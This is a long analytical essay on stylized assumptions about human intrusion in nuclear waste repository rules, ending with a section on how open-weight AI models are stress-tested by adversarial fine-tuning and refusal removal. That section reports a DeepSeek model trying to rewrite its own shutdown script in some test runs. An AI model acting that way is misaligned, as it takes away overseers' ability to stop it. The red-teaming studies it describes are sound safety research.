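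Even so, a comparison that assumes a hit can mislead designers. Suppose an engineer fills each canister only halfway. A borehole through one canister now releases about half as much, so the test result improves. But the repository needs twice as many canisters, and a hole drilled at random is about twice as likely to hit one, so the average release over all possible holes has not changed. To notice this, designers need at least a rough estimate of the chance that a hole hits a canister, even if nobody can say how often people will drill.

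### What national rules require

The table compares six approaches. The last one is for shallow sites, where intrusion is easier.

| Country or site | Intrusion considered | Role of probability | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Yucca Mountain | One borehole through a waste package | None; the hit is certain | Must meet a dose limit of 0.15 or 1 mSv a year |
| United States, WIPP | Repeated drilling at the past century's average rate | Included in the calculation | Must meet limits on total releases |
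| South Korea | Human intrusion as a single scenario | Needed for the risk limit | Must meet limits of 10 mSv a year and a yearly risk of 1 in a million |
| Sweden | Stylized intrusions that weaken the repository | Classed as "less probable" and left out of the total risk | Reported separately |
| Finland | Unintentional disturbance or intrusion after closure | Classed as speculative | Reported separately, as an illustration |
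| United Kingdom, near-surface sites | Stylized intrusions that the guidance does not define | Intrusion is treated as inevitable | The applicant explores the consequences |

South Korea's two limits together require the applicant to account for the probability of intrusion, which the ICRP wanted to leave out. Using the EPA's conversion from dose to cancer risk, 5 mSv a year carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,500. To get that below 1 in a million, the applicant would have to show that the chance of intrusion is less than about 1 in 290. The dose limit is more lenient than Yucca Mountain's, but the risk limit may not be, depending on what probability the regulator accepts.

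Sweden and Finland have considered intrusion in actual license reviews. Kessler and colleagues report that both applicants first addressed it through their choice of site. They put their repositories at great depth, in rock they assumed would have no economic value to later generations, and planned plugs and seals to block routes from the surface. Both then analyzed stylized intrusions.

The Swedish application considered scenarios in which intrusion makes the repository work less well. Sweden limits the yearly risk to 1 in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group, but the intrusion results did not count toward that limit. The Finnish applicant acknowledged that it could not fully justify its stylized assumptions or show how cautious they were, so it kept the intrusion results apart from its main scenarios. Separating the results is more candid than comparing them with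 a limit, which can make the same assumptions look firmer than they are. It also means that a high dose in the intrusion results would not by itself have led to a refusal.

British guidance for near-surface sites treats inadvertent intrusion as inevitable once controls on the site have ended, though it considers the timing and type unpredictable. Sweden and Finland, by contrast, choose deep, unattractive rock, where they expect intrusion to be unlikely. The British guidance does not define intrusion scenarios, so Scotland's environment regulator asked the Health Protection Agency for suitable ones for a facility 15 to 65 meters below ground. This difference between the rules reflects evidence, because much of it comes from depth, and ordinary building work can reach a shallow site but not a deep one.

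The earliest date of intrusion is harder to justify with evidence. Finnish guidance has used 200 years after closure and French guidance 500. These dates depend on how long people will control the site or remember what is there, and the Academy's committee found no scientific basis for relying on institutions for more than a few centuries. Cesium-137 goes through ten half-lives in the 300 years between the two dates, so a driller at the later date would encounter about a thousandth as much of it. For Yucca Mountain, DOE used a date of 200,000 years after closure.

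Countries also differ on whose exposure they assess. Kessler and colleagues observe that regulators usually concentrate on people exposed to later leakage and pay little attention to the immediate effects on the intruders. A set of dose models published in Finland, however, covers both the drillers and people exposed to contaminated material that the crew leaves behind. Its 58 scenarios combine different drilling techniques, rock formations and repository materials. All are meant to be simple and stylized, but an applicant told to assume inadvertent drilling still has many choices to make.

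One difference is the assumed state of the borehole. Gobien, Garisto and colleagues modeled an open borehole left by inadvertent intruders in *Assessment of Disruptive Scenarios of a Canadian Used Fuel Repository*. They also modeled an open or poorly sealed borehole with no intrusion. At Yucca Mountain, DOE assumed that the hole would soon fill with rubble.

Limits for an undisturbed repository vary widely too. Germany allows 0.01 mSv a year for probable developments, while France allows 25 times as much, 0.25 mSv, for normal scenarios. The German limit applies for a million years and the French one for 10,000. Research is unlikely to remove these differences, because they depend on how much risk a country accepts and how far ahead it wants to calculate.

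### Flintstones, Waltons and Jetsons

Most rules assume that future people will live much as people do now, usually to avoid speculation. Kessler and colleagues offer a stronger reason for this assumption by sorting possible future societies into three groups, named after American television families, and asking which group a leaking repository would harm most.

| Society | Can reach deep groundwater or the waste | Can detect radioactivity | Expected harm |
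|---|---|---|---|
| Flintstones (hunter-gatherers) | No | No | Small |
| Waltons (farming, wells and drilling) | Yes | No | Greatest |
| Jetsons (advanced technology) | Yes | Yes | Little or none |

The Flintstones cannot drill, and most of them die of other causes before a cancer can develop. The Jetsons would find the contamination and avoid it, and may be able to cure cancer anyway. Only the Waltons have wells and irrigation but cannot detect contamination in the water. The committee concludes that a repository safe enough for them is almost certainly safe enough for the others. If that is right, a regulator does not need to know which society will exist, and assuming the Waltons sets an upper bound on the risk instead of being an arbitrary choice.

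The argument is a good reason to assume that nobody tests the water, but a weaker reason for the other usual assumptions. The committee compares the Waltons to Americans in the decades around 1900, but in 1895 nobody had the equipment to pump water from as deep as the water table under Yucca Mountain. The worst case combines today's drilling rigs with the knowledge of radiation people had in about 1890. No society has ever had that combination, but it is a reasonable cautious assumption.

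The committee also wants to keep basing the reference person's diet on current local practice. At Yucca Mountain, that person buys most of their food from elsewhere. A family that grows its own food with contaminated water would resemble the Waltons more closely and receive a higher dose, so the bounding argument supports using the subsistence farmer whom Pigford favored in 1995 and the EPA rejected.

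In a technologically advanced future like that of the Jetsons, radiation detectors would protect people only if they used them, and the Academy's committee saw no sound basis for judging how likely that is.

### A single borehole for every US site

The committee's main purpose was to propose a new US standard for repositories other than Yucca Mountain and WIPP. At present, any such site would fall under the EPA's general standard, which dates from 1985. The committee objects to including the probability of intrusion as WIPP does, because uncertainty about human behavior can then dominate the licensing decision, whatever the quality of the site. It prefers a single borehole on the Yucca Mountain model, with some changes:

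- The drillers may be looking for any natural resource, and the hole connects the waste to aquifers both above and below it.
- The intrusion happens when drillers could first go through a package without noticing, or 1,000 years after closure, whichever comes first.
- The applicant calculates doses only for the first 10,000 years.
- The applicant may skip the calculation by showing that inadvertent and undetected intrusion is very unlikely.

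As at Yucca Mountain, only releases through groundwater would count. The committee argues that doses from waste brought to the surface would be similar for all repositories of similar design, so calculating them would not help anyone choose between sites. That is true, but the doses would still matter to anyone deciding whether to build a repository at all.

If the same rule had applied to DOE's design for Yucca Mountain, the assumed drilling would have taken place at 1,000 years instead of 200,000. The package would have held about 97 percent of its original plutonium-239 instead of 0.3 percent, or more than 300 times as much. The dose would not rise by the same factor, because plutonium dissolves poorly and moves slowly through rock. The applicant could also no longer postpone the intrusion by forecasting slow corrosion. The committee calls 1,000 years a conservative estimate for many designs,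 and justifies a fixed date partly on the grounds that the whole event is stylized.

The option to skip the calculation is the weakest part of the proposal. Its aim is sensible, because a rule that assumes one borehole everywhere gives developers no reason to avoid places with oil or minerals. But to use the option, applicants would have to argue about how likely future drilling is, and the single borehole was meant to make that argument unnecessary.

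The committee endorses the EPA's definition of a "very unlikely" event as one with less than 1 chance in 100 million per year. If that definition applied here, the chance over 10,000 years would have to be below about 1 in 10,000. That is what Merkhofer and Keeney estimated for Yucca Mountain in 1987, so an applicant could have used their paper to avoid the intrusion test.

### Changes to US rules since 2025

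The EPA has not adopted a new general standard, but the NRC has been revising many of its regulations in response to a presidential order of May 2025. In December 2025 it proposed adding conditional expiry dates to several obsolete regulations, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. The NRC completed the Sunset Rule in January 2026 and lists about 40 affected parts, including both of its repository regulations, Parts 60 and 63. Their inclusion in such a long list does not in itself indicate any change to the borehole scenario.

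Intrusion plays a larger role in the NRC's plans for waste that is less radioactive. In June 2026 the agency proposed new requirements for low-level waste sites, including an intruder assessment, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to issue new Part 61 rules for low-level waste disposal* (2026). Sites that accept significant amounts of long-lived material would have to show compliance for 10,000 years, and other sites for 1,000. Beyond 10,000 years, the analysis for long-lived waste could be more qualitative. A separate NRC proposal on fusion machines would also introduce an intruder assessment for waste disposal sites.

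### Evidence or copying?

Evidence supports the agreement that nobody can predict intrusion. Drilling and farming changed greatly within a century, and specialists in any country can check that. The focus on inadvertent intruders depends less on evidence about the future than on an ethical judgment that people who knowingly dig up the waste are responsible for the result. A country could reach that judgment independently.

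There are many signs that countries copied the stylized scenarios themselves. Kessler and colleagues note that many smaller countries adopt the IAEA's standards as their own. In South Korea, *Review on Assessment Methodology for Human Intrusion Into a Repository* (Cho et al., 2016) bases its premises about intrusion on international recommendations and the discussions in HIDRA. The influence also runs in both directions. The Academy's committee took its "cautious, but reasonable" test from the ICRP, which later gave much the same reason as the committee for leaving out probabilities.

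Countries cooperate closely, as the work on reference biospheres shows. The IAEA thanks 13 organizations for funding a project that supported its 2025 update of BIOMASS, including Sweden's regulator and the company it regulates, and the Swiss regulator and waste organization. The IAEA says it intends the result to help new assessments stay consistent with those of more advanced programs. Some experts also work for several countries. Michael Apted, a member of the American Nuclear Society's committee, has consulted for 12 other national programs.

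Copying conventions lets a country with one reactor use methods that others have already tested, and it lets reviewers compare results across borders. But agreement among rules that share an origin is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among separate measurements of a half-life. The American Nuclear Society's committee cites practice in many other countries to support the single borehole. That practice is good evidence that regulators can work with such a rule, but little evidence that one borehole is the right number.

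## When is a stylized assumption an honest convention, and when is it a hidden guess?

A stylized assumption is an honest convention when the people who rely on the result know that a regulator chose the assumption and can see how much the result depends on it. It is a hidden guess when the result depends on an unstated belief about what is likely. The same sentence can be an instruction for a calculation in one document and a finding in another, so readers can't tell from a regulation's wording which it is.

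The best argument for conventions is that licensing could not finish without them. EPA wrote in 2001 that speculation about future societies "can be endless". In a hearing, each side could keep calling experts to describe new futures that no evidence rules out. A fixed assumption also lets regulators treat applicants alike. This matters little at Yucca Mountain, which has only one applicant, but it would matter more under a general standard for several sites.

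Conventions also produce claims that someone can check. Engineers can check whether one hole of a given width, drilled through one package after 200,000 years, would give a person downstream more than 1 mSv a year, whereas nobody can check a claim that a repository will never hurt anyone. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Yucca Mountain Standards*, the summary of the 1995 report, the calculation is about as uncertain as the geology and the engineering once regulators have fixed the exposure scenario. What people will do is still uncertain, so the result holds only if the assumed scenario occurs, and it misleads anyone who hears it without that condition.

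### False statements that everyone knows to be false

Lawyers have long used statements they know to be false. A court may treat a corporation as a person, for example, so that rules written for people also cover companies. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote a classic account of these legal fictions in the early 1930s. Soifer's *Reviewing Legal Fictions* quotes his definition of a legal fiction as either "a statement propounded with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or a false statement that people recognize as useful.

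Unlike a lie, a fiction works even though everyone involved knows it is false. The assumption that society will stay the same for a million years is a fiction in this sense, because the EPA did not believe it and told commenters that many other futures are possible.

Assumptions about future people can't simply be removed from a calculation, unlike the fictions Fuller compared to scaffolding, which builders take down once the building is finished. Without the reference person, DOE would have no dose to compare with the limit. But analysts can replace the assumption with another one and see how much the result changes.

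Soifer doubts that fictions stay as harmless as Fuller hoped. Once people accept a fiction, it shapes their thinking, and its use can spread. The idea that a corporation is a person is now used far beyond the constitutional purposes for which the US Supreme Court first adopted it in 1886.

A fiction can also mislead people who never learned that it is one. The law professor Karen Petroski, building on Fuller, studies where legal language stops communicating. "Reasonably maximally exposed individual" is probably an example. The EPA uses the phrase as a defined term, but a resident of Amargosa Valley could easily take it to mean the worst-off real person. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service told Congress that DOE expected a maximum mean individual dose of 2 mrem a year, without mentioning the assumed diet and water use behind that figure.

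### Does testing a single event avoid probabilities?

Testing an intrusion by its consequences alone, as the Academy's committee advised, seems to keep guesses about people out of the decision. To see whether it does, it helps to write out the total risk from every possible intrusion:

total risk = (p₁ × c₁) + (p₂ × c₂) + … + (pₙ × cₙ)

Each p is the probability of one kind of intrusion, and each c is the dose it would cause. The Yucca Mountain rule requires DOE to calculate only c₁, the dose from one borehole through one package, and to compare it with the limit for an undisturbed repository. An analyst who calculated the whole sum with p₁ set to 1 and every other probability set to 0 would always reach the same decision, so the rule still contains probabilities.

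The regulators do not believe these numbers. The probability of 1 matters less than the zeros, because it follows from using the same limit for both tests. A regulator who allowed ten times the dose from an intrusion would in effect give the borehole a probability of 1 in 10. But changing the limit would still give no weight to an intrusion that DOE does not have to calculate.

The zeros can decide which design gets a license. Suppose that the limit is 1 mSv a year, that people might either drill a borehole or dig a mine shaft, and that two designs would perform as follows:

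| | Yearly dose after a borehole | Yearly dose after a mine shaft | Borehole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.5 mSv | 50 mSv | Pass |
| Design B | 1.5 mSv | 10 mSv | Fail |

If p is the probability of the borehole and q the probability of the shaft, the expected dose is 0.5p + 50q for design A and 1.5p + 10q for design B. Design A is safer only if p is more than 40 times q. A regulator who licenses A and refuses B therefore acts as if boreholes were more than 40 times as likely as shafts. That may well be true, but the regulator has not said so, and the committee thought nobody could know.

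Defenders of the rule reply that it measures resilience rather than risk, as the committee intended. A doctor can likewise use a treadmill test to learn how a patient's heart copes with strain without knowing how often the patient runs.

This is a good reply when the tested event shows how the repository responds to damage in general. If waste moves slowly from one broken package to the aquifer and on to the wells, it will probably also move slowly from five. The reply also works when engineers use the result to improve a design and no license depends on it.

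The reply works less well for kinds of harm that the tested event does not resemble. If a crew brings waste to the surface, slow groundwater protects nobody, so a good result on the borehole test doesn't show that people would be safe. The reply also leaves open how much resilience is enough. At Yucca Mountain a dose limit sets that level. The EPA based its limit of 15 mrem a year on an estimated chance of fatal cancer, so using the test to decide a license makes risk part of it again.

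The choice of event also reflects a view of what is likely. The EPA picked a crew with today's equipment and told DOE to leave out unlikely natural events that might add to the release. The National Academies recommended that regulators identify, before licensing begins, which scenarios they will exclude from the main risk calculation. Publishing that list still gives the excluded events no weight, but it lets people see what was excluded and object.

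### Which mistake is worse?

If the evidence doesn't determine which assumption to use, someone has to choose one on other grounds. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand stronger evidence, for example, that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

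The philosopher Heather Douglas later extended this argument to choices that scientists make earlier in their work. In one of her examples, from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumors. Counting the doubtful cases as tumors makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless exposure, while counting them as healthy makes regulators more likely to allow a harmful one.

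An exposure scenario involves the same kind of choice. A harsh scenario makes the regulator more likely to refuse a safe repository, and a mild one makes it more likely to license an unsafe one. Refusal can also be dangerous, because the waste then stays where it is. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), which concerned the Yucca Mountain rules, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit noted that there were more than 100 temporary storage sites in 39 states, and that over 161 million people lived within 75 miles of one. When a regulator assumes how much water a future village will pump, it is also deciding how to divide the danger between the people near those sites and the village.

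The committee came close to saying this. The National Research Council wrote that there is "no sharp dividing line between science and policy".

Douglas accepted that values may help determine how much evidence is enough, but not that they may replace evidence. By that standard, a regulator may assume that people use a lot of contaminated water because underestimating the dose would be worse than overestimating it. It may not then report the dose as a finding about how people will live, and it certainly may not choose an assumption because it lets the site pass.

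### What did Nevada and campaigners object to?

Opponents of Yucca Mountain accused the government of picking values in this way. Kamps (2005) wrote in *Public Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Draft Revisions*, on behalf of an antinuclear group, that the agency had shaped its new proposal to keep the site "licensable". The state of Nevada called the same proposal "unlawful and arbitrary".

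Kamps's best evidence was EPA's choice of statistic. For the period after 10,000 years, EPA proposed to compare its limit of 350 mrem a year with the median of DOE's simulated doses, although it kept the mean for the earlier period. According to Kamps, an earlier DOE assessment had estimated that when doses peak, the mean would be about 600 mrem a year, above the limit, and the median about 200, below it.

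One technical reason to use the median is that a few extreme simulations can pull the mean far from the typical result. But people are harmed most in those extreme simulations, and the median gives them less weight. DOE's results were already available when the EPA proposed using the median, which is consistent with Kamps's charge but doesn't prove it.

Kamps went too far in claiming that half of the doses to the public could exceed the limit. DOE simulates the dose to the same hypothetical person under many possible futures, so the median is the midpoint of those simulated doses, not of the doses that different residents of a valley would receive.

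The EPA dropped both numbers in 2008. It returned to the mean after commenters pointed out that the Academy's report had recommended it, and it lowered the limit to 100 mrem after new data undermined its estimates of background radiation. By then DOE expected such low doses that neither change affected whether the site would pass. Still, the agency corrected itself because it had published its numbers and reasons, so opponents could attack them. Kamps complained that even this process was too closed, since the EPA had met privately with DOE and the NRC soon after the 2004 ruling and had refused to extend the 90-day comment period.

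Another objection was to the EPA's use of present-day life as the standard. Kamps wrote that Western Shoshone people hunted and gathered around Yucca Mountain until the federal government took the land for nuclear tests in 1951. Kamps added that they might return, and that their way of life could expose them to much higher doses. Kamps also suggested that the rural way of life in the EPA's rule might be only about 25 years old. In 2001, the EPA had told tribal commenters that they appeared to use the area intermittently, while the reference person lives above the contamination all year, and that wild plants and animals would add little to the dose.

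The EPA may be right about the visits people make now, but its reply does not cover people who might live near the mountain again. Very few people live there today, partly because the government removed people or kept them out. A rule that copies present conditions therefore treats the effects of that decision as a neutral starting point.

Nevada also worried that the standard would influence decisions it was not designed for. In November 2001 the state asked the court to suspend the EPA's rule, arguing that the rule created a "risk of prejudicial bureaucratic momentum" toward choosing the site. The government replied that no step in the selection would be based on the EPA's standards until DOE applied for a license (Cruden, Vaden and colleagues, 2001, *Opposition to Nevada's Motion for Expedited Briefing and Stay Pending Review*).

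But according to the same filing, DOE could declare the site suitable if it was likely to meet those standards. The Energy Secretary soon did so and recommended the site to the President based on that finding. Nevada was right on this point, because the result of a stylized calculation had become a reason to choose the mountain years before anyone reviewed the calculation for a license.

### What did the 2004 ruling decide?

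In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the parts of the EPA's standard and the NRC's rule that required DOE to show compliance for only 10,000 years. Congress had required the EPA's standard to be consistent with the Academy's findings, and the Academy had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. The court added that it might have seen the case very differently if the EPA had started from the Academy's advice and then adjusted it for policy reasons.

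The EPA had defended the limit partly by arguing that nobody can predict human activity more than a few centuries ahead. The court replied that the Academy knew this and still recommended a longer period. The argument was also weak. If human activity becomes unpredictable after a few centuries, it is as unpredictable in the year 9,000 as in the year 900,000, so this is no reason to set the limit between those dates. Regulators had fixed the reference person by rule so that the calculation could continue despite this uncertainty.

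DOE warned in 1999 that a much longer period would be "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". In 2008 it submitted a license application with dose calculations for the longer period.

The court upheld the rest of the EPA's standard, including the boundary of the controlled area around the repository. This area can extend up to 5 kilometers in most directions and about 18 kilometers to the south, the direction in which the groundwater flows. DOE calculates the reference person's dose just outside it. Nevada had argued that people were likely to settle and grow food much closer to the repository and would receive higher doses there.

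The EPA answered that, by its calculations, water from more than 300 feet down costs more to pump than it is worth for irrigation, and that groundwater inside the boundary is generally deeper than that. A DOE draft study projected that someone 5 kilometers away who only drank the water would receive a lower dose than someone 20 kilometers away who also ate food grown with it. The court thought this was a reasonable basis for the boundary and said it owed the agency great deference on such a question.

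These are today's costs. The EPA had said that economic conditions are impossible to predict, so it would assume that current ones continue indefinitely. The court called this an "odd aspect" of the agency's reasoning but let it stand because Nevada had not challenged it.

The EPA's reasoning is odd because it turns a convention into a forecast. The agency calculated as if costs stay the same, and concluded that people are unlikely to farm near Yucca Mountain. An instruction to hold costs fixed can't be false, but the conclusion will be false if pumping becomes cheap enough or food expensive enough. The agency had published its assumption, so it hid nothing, but anyone who reads only the conclusion will take it for a finding about the future.

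The court upheld the boundary, but it only asked whether the EPA had a reasonable basis for its choice, so the ruling does not show that the assumption behind the boundary is sound. The court did not review the single borehole or the reference person's diet, because Nevada challenged other parts of the EPA's standard.

### Six questions

These arguments lead to six questions that one can ask about any stylized assumption.

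1. Is it declared as a convention? A fiction is harmless only if the people who use it know that it is one.
2. Did someone other than the applicant set it, in public? The applicant gains from a mild assumption, and opponents can only attack numbers that they can see.
3. Is the result stated conditionally? Without the "if", a calculation turns into a forecast.
4. Is the direction of error known? A regulator who knows whether an assumption overstates or understates the dose also knows which mistake it is risking.
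5. Has the effect of other choices been shown? This reveals how much weight the assumption carries, and what the regulator has left out.
6. Does anything trigger revision? People who have got used to an assumption are unlikely to reopen it unprompted.

The table applies these questions to the three US conventions.

| Question | Yucca Mountain borehole | WIPP drilling rate | RMEI |
|---|---|---|---|
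| Declared as a convention? | Yes | Partly; DOE also describes its model as predicting releases | Mostly; the EPA calls the person speculative but defends the location as likely |
| Set by someone else, in public? | Mostly; DOE works out the drilling date | Yes | Yes |
| Result stated conditionally? | Yes | No; the probabilities appear without the condition that drilling continues at the same rate | Partly; the condition is hidden in a technical name |
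| Direction of error known? | For most single assumptions, but not for the whole | Partly; too low for the current boom, probably too high for later millennia | No |
| Effect of other choices shown? | Partly; not for early drilling or waste on the surface | Yes; the site still passes after the rate has tripled | Partly; the NRC declined to include a subsistence farmer |
| Anything that triggers revision? | No | Yes, until the repository closes | No |

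Some of these scores are open to argument. On the second question, the EPA and the NRC fixed the number of holes and the drilling method, but the Department of Energy (DOE) still decides a good deal. Its *Yucca Mountain Science and Engineering Report* lists further assumptions in the intrusion model, such as how much water the hole collects, which type of package the drill hits and how fast the waste dissolves. Most of these concern water, metal and chemistry, where reviewers can ask for evidence, so they are less worrying than letting DOE choose how many holes people drill.

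The borehole assumption does best on the third question because its condition is part of the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations limits the dose to the reference person "in the event of human intrusion", so the requirement is hard to quote without the condition.

Revision can also benefit an applicant. *Affidavit Dated February 4, 2002* (2002), a statement critical of the project, alleges that DOE changed its own site-suitability rules after it became apparent that Yucca Mountain could not meet the original ones. A trigger for revision is more trustworthy if someone sets it in advance, as Congress did by requiring WIPP's regular recertification. Yucca Mountain would also have had occasions for review, since the National Academies expected DOE to repeat its assessment during construction and operation and again before sealing the repository. But the rules set no date for reviewing the assumptions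 about the borehole or the reference person's habits.

An assumption is a hidden guess only if it rests on an unstated belief and the result depends on that belief. Because an assumption can have one of these features without the other, the three conventions shouldn't be ranked by adding up the answers. DOE often leaves out the condition behind the WIPP drilling rate, but this does little harm, because the site would pass with a very different rate. The EPA was much more open about the reference person, but the calculated dose depends heavily on that person's water and food.

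The borehole rule is mostly an honest convention, but its drilling date depends on a hidden guess that a crew will stop if it hits a package that hasn't corroded yet. The rule doesn't state this guess or require DOE to calculate what happens if it is wrong.

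## What do current assessments assume about people who modify released AI models?

Developers who assess an open-weight model before release already make stylized assumptions about the people who will modify it, though they rarely call them that. OpenAI assumed a team of experts with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. A group of safety researchers assumed an attacker who trains the model on no more than about 300 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tests its models without the company's own filters, roughly as an outsider would run them.

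Each of these assumptions describes one person who modifies a model, in enough detail to run a test, much as the Yucca Mountain assumption describes a single borehole. Regulators set the borehole assumption by rule, but the people running the AI tests chose their own assumptions.

### OpenAI's expert team

Developers had often judged the danger of an open-weight release by the share of unsafe requests the model refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will alter the released version before using it. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they altered it themselves and measured how dangerous it became.

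The gpt-oss assessment assumes an adversary who understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That restriction makes sense because someone who could build one would gain little from the release.

The adversary wants the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. The team left it out because it thought the model was far from a dangerous level and would remain so after a modest amount of extra training.

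The researchers made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused unsafe requests and had lost little of its general ability. They then trained further versions to be as good as possible at biology or cybersecurity. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

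In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and the extra training made little difference. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints.

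Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available from open models, but would not advance them substantially. These findings and other considerations, such as the available safeguards, contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues listed several ways in which a real adversary might do better than the expert team, including larger and more varied training data and better software tools around the model, so the team's results are not an upper bound. The comparison with other open models, by contrast, overstated how much gpt-oss added to what an attacker could already do, because the team did not give those models the same extra training and so underestimated them.

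Comparing each new model with existing ones also allows small increases in capability to add up, which no single assessment can reveal. If each release may be 5 percent more capable than the best open model before it, 15 releases in a row can double the capability (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1). Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

### A fixed amount of further training

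O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, assumed a much less wealthy modifier. They tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing about 8 percent of the documents in the main training data for containing terms linked to biological threats. Then they tried to teach the models the missing knowledge.

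They measured that knowledge with harmless questions on neighboring subjects. The filtered models still did badly after 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens, where each step is one adjustment of the model's parameters. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

| | Wallace and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
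|---|---|---|
| Skill | Experts with strong training infrastructure | Enough to run a standard training job |
| Data | Specialist material that the team collects or creates | 24,453 existing documents on biology related to threats |
| Computing power | A seven-figure sum in dollars | About 17 hours on two data-center chips |
| Goal | The greatest possible ability in biology and cybersecurity | Knowledge that the filter had kept out |
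| Compared with | Three open models and o3 | An unfiltered version of the same model, and versions with other safeguards |

O'Brien and colleagues were not sure whether 10,000 steps is enough. It is far more than earlier safeguards could resist, but they called it "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, but that is no reason to think an attacker would.

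They thought good data might be a more serious obstacle. The dataset and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. But O'Brien and colleagues said nobody understands well how the effort put into such data relates to the harm it makes possible. If data is the real limit, a test defined by the number of training steps measures the wrong resource.

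The result also depends on what else the attacker does. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, and none of the safeguards withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and trained the model further.

The study also included a modifier with no bad intentions. The researchers trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge that filtering had kept out, but a safeguard added after the main training quickly stopped working. This modifier resembles the inadvertent intruder at a repository. Unlike the Yucca Mountain rule, assessments of AI models focus on deliberate modifiers, probably because such people mostly endanger others rather than themselves.

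### Assessments in 2026

In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests on variants whose refusals it had suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company also fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities, and that four outside organizations tested the model before release.

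As in OpenAI's study, the main question was whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company concluded that this was unlikely. It also accepted that a model that only matches existing ones might still add risk by making the same harmful ability easier to use, so it considered how accessible Inkling is and how easily people can customize it.

The model card advises people who build on Inkling to put filters around it. This can be sensible advice for most users, since filters help people who want their product to be safe. But it doesn't address the worst case, because a hostile modifier will leave the filters out.

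DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. The company now approves online services and open-weight releases separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so a model that is safe enough to offer online may still be too dangerous to publish. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

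| Tier | Capability in the field concerned | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same committee's approval, and a documented margin of safety |

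For every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek runs tests with the filters of its online service switched off. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, explains that this is meant to approximate what outsiders will have once they hold the weights. Neither news report mentions further training as part of this test. The test assumes a person who downloads the model and runs it unchanged, which is a much weaker assumption than OpenAI's team of experts.

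Even this weak assumption can change the result considerably. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model, in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them.

DeepSeek's tiers also depend on what its competitors publish. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, with the full weights following on the 27th. It beat every rival on one coding leaderboard, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. If a release like this is also the strongest open model in one of the four risk fields, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without having changed. That is reasonable if the question is how much danger a release adds, but it also means that the least cautious developer partly decides how carefully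 the others must check their models.

### What public bodies have fixed

The European Union's AI Act gives certain duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

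A modifier often can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model. In that case, according to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes, and the threshold does not apply to the original developer's own later training.

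This is a regulatory convention, like the 3,000 acre-feet of water at Yucca Mountain, but its purpose is to determine who has legal duties. It doesn't specify what kind of modifier a developer should prepare for.

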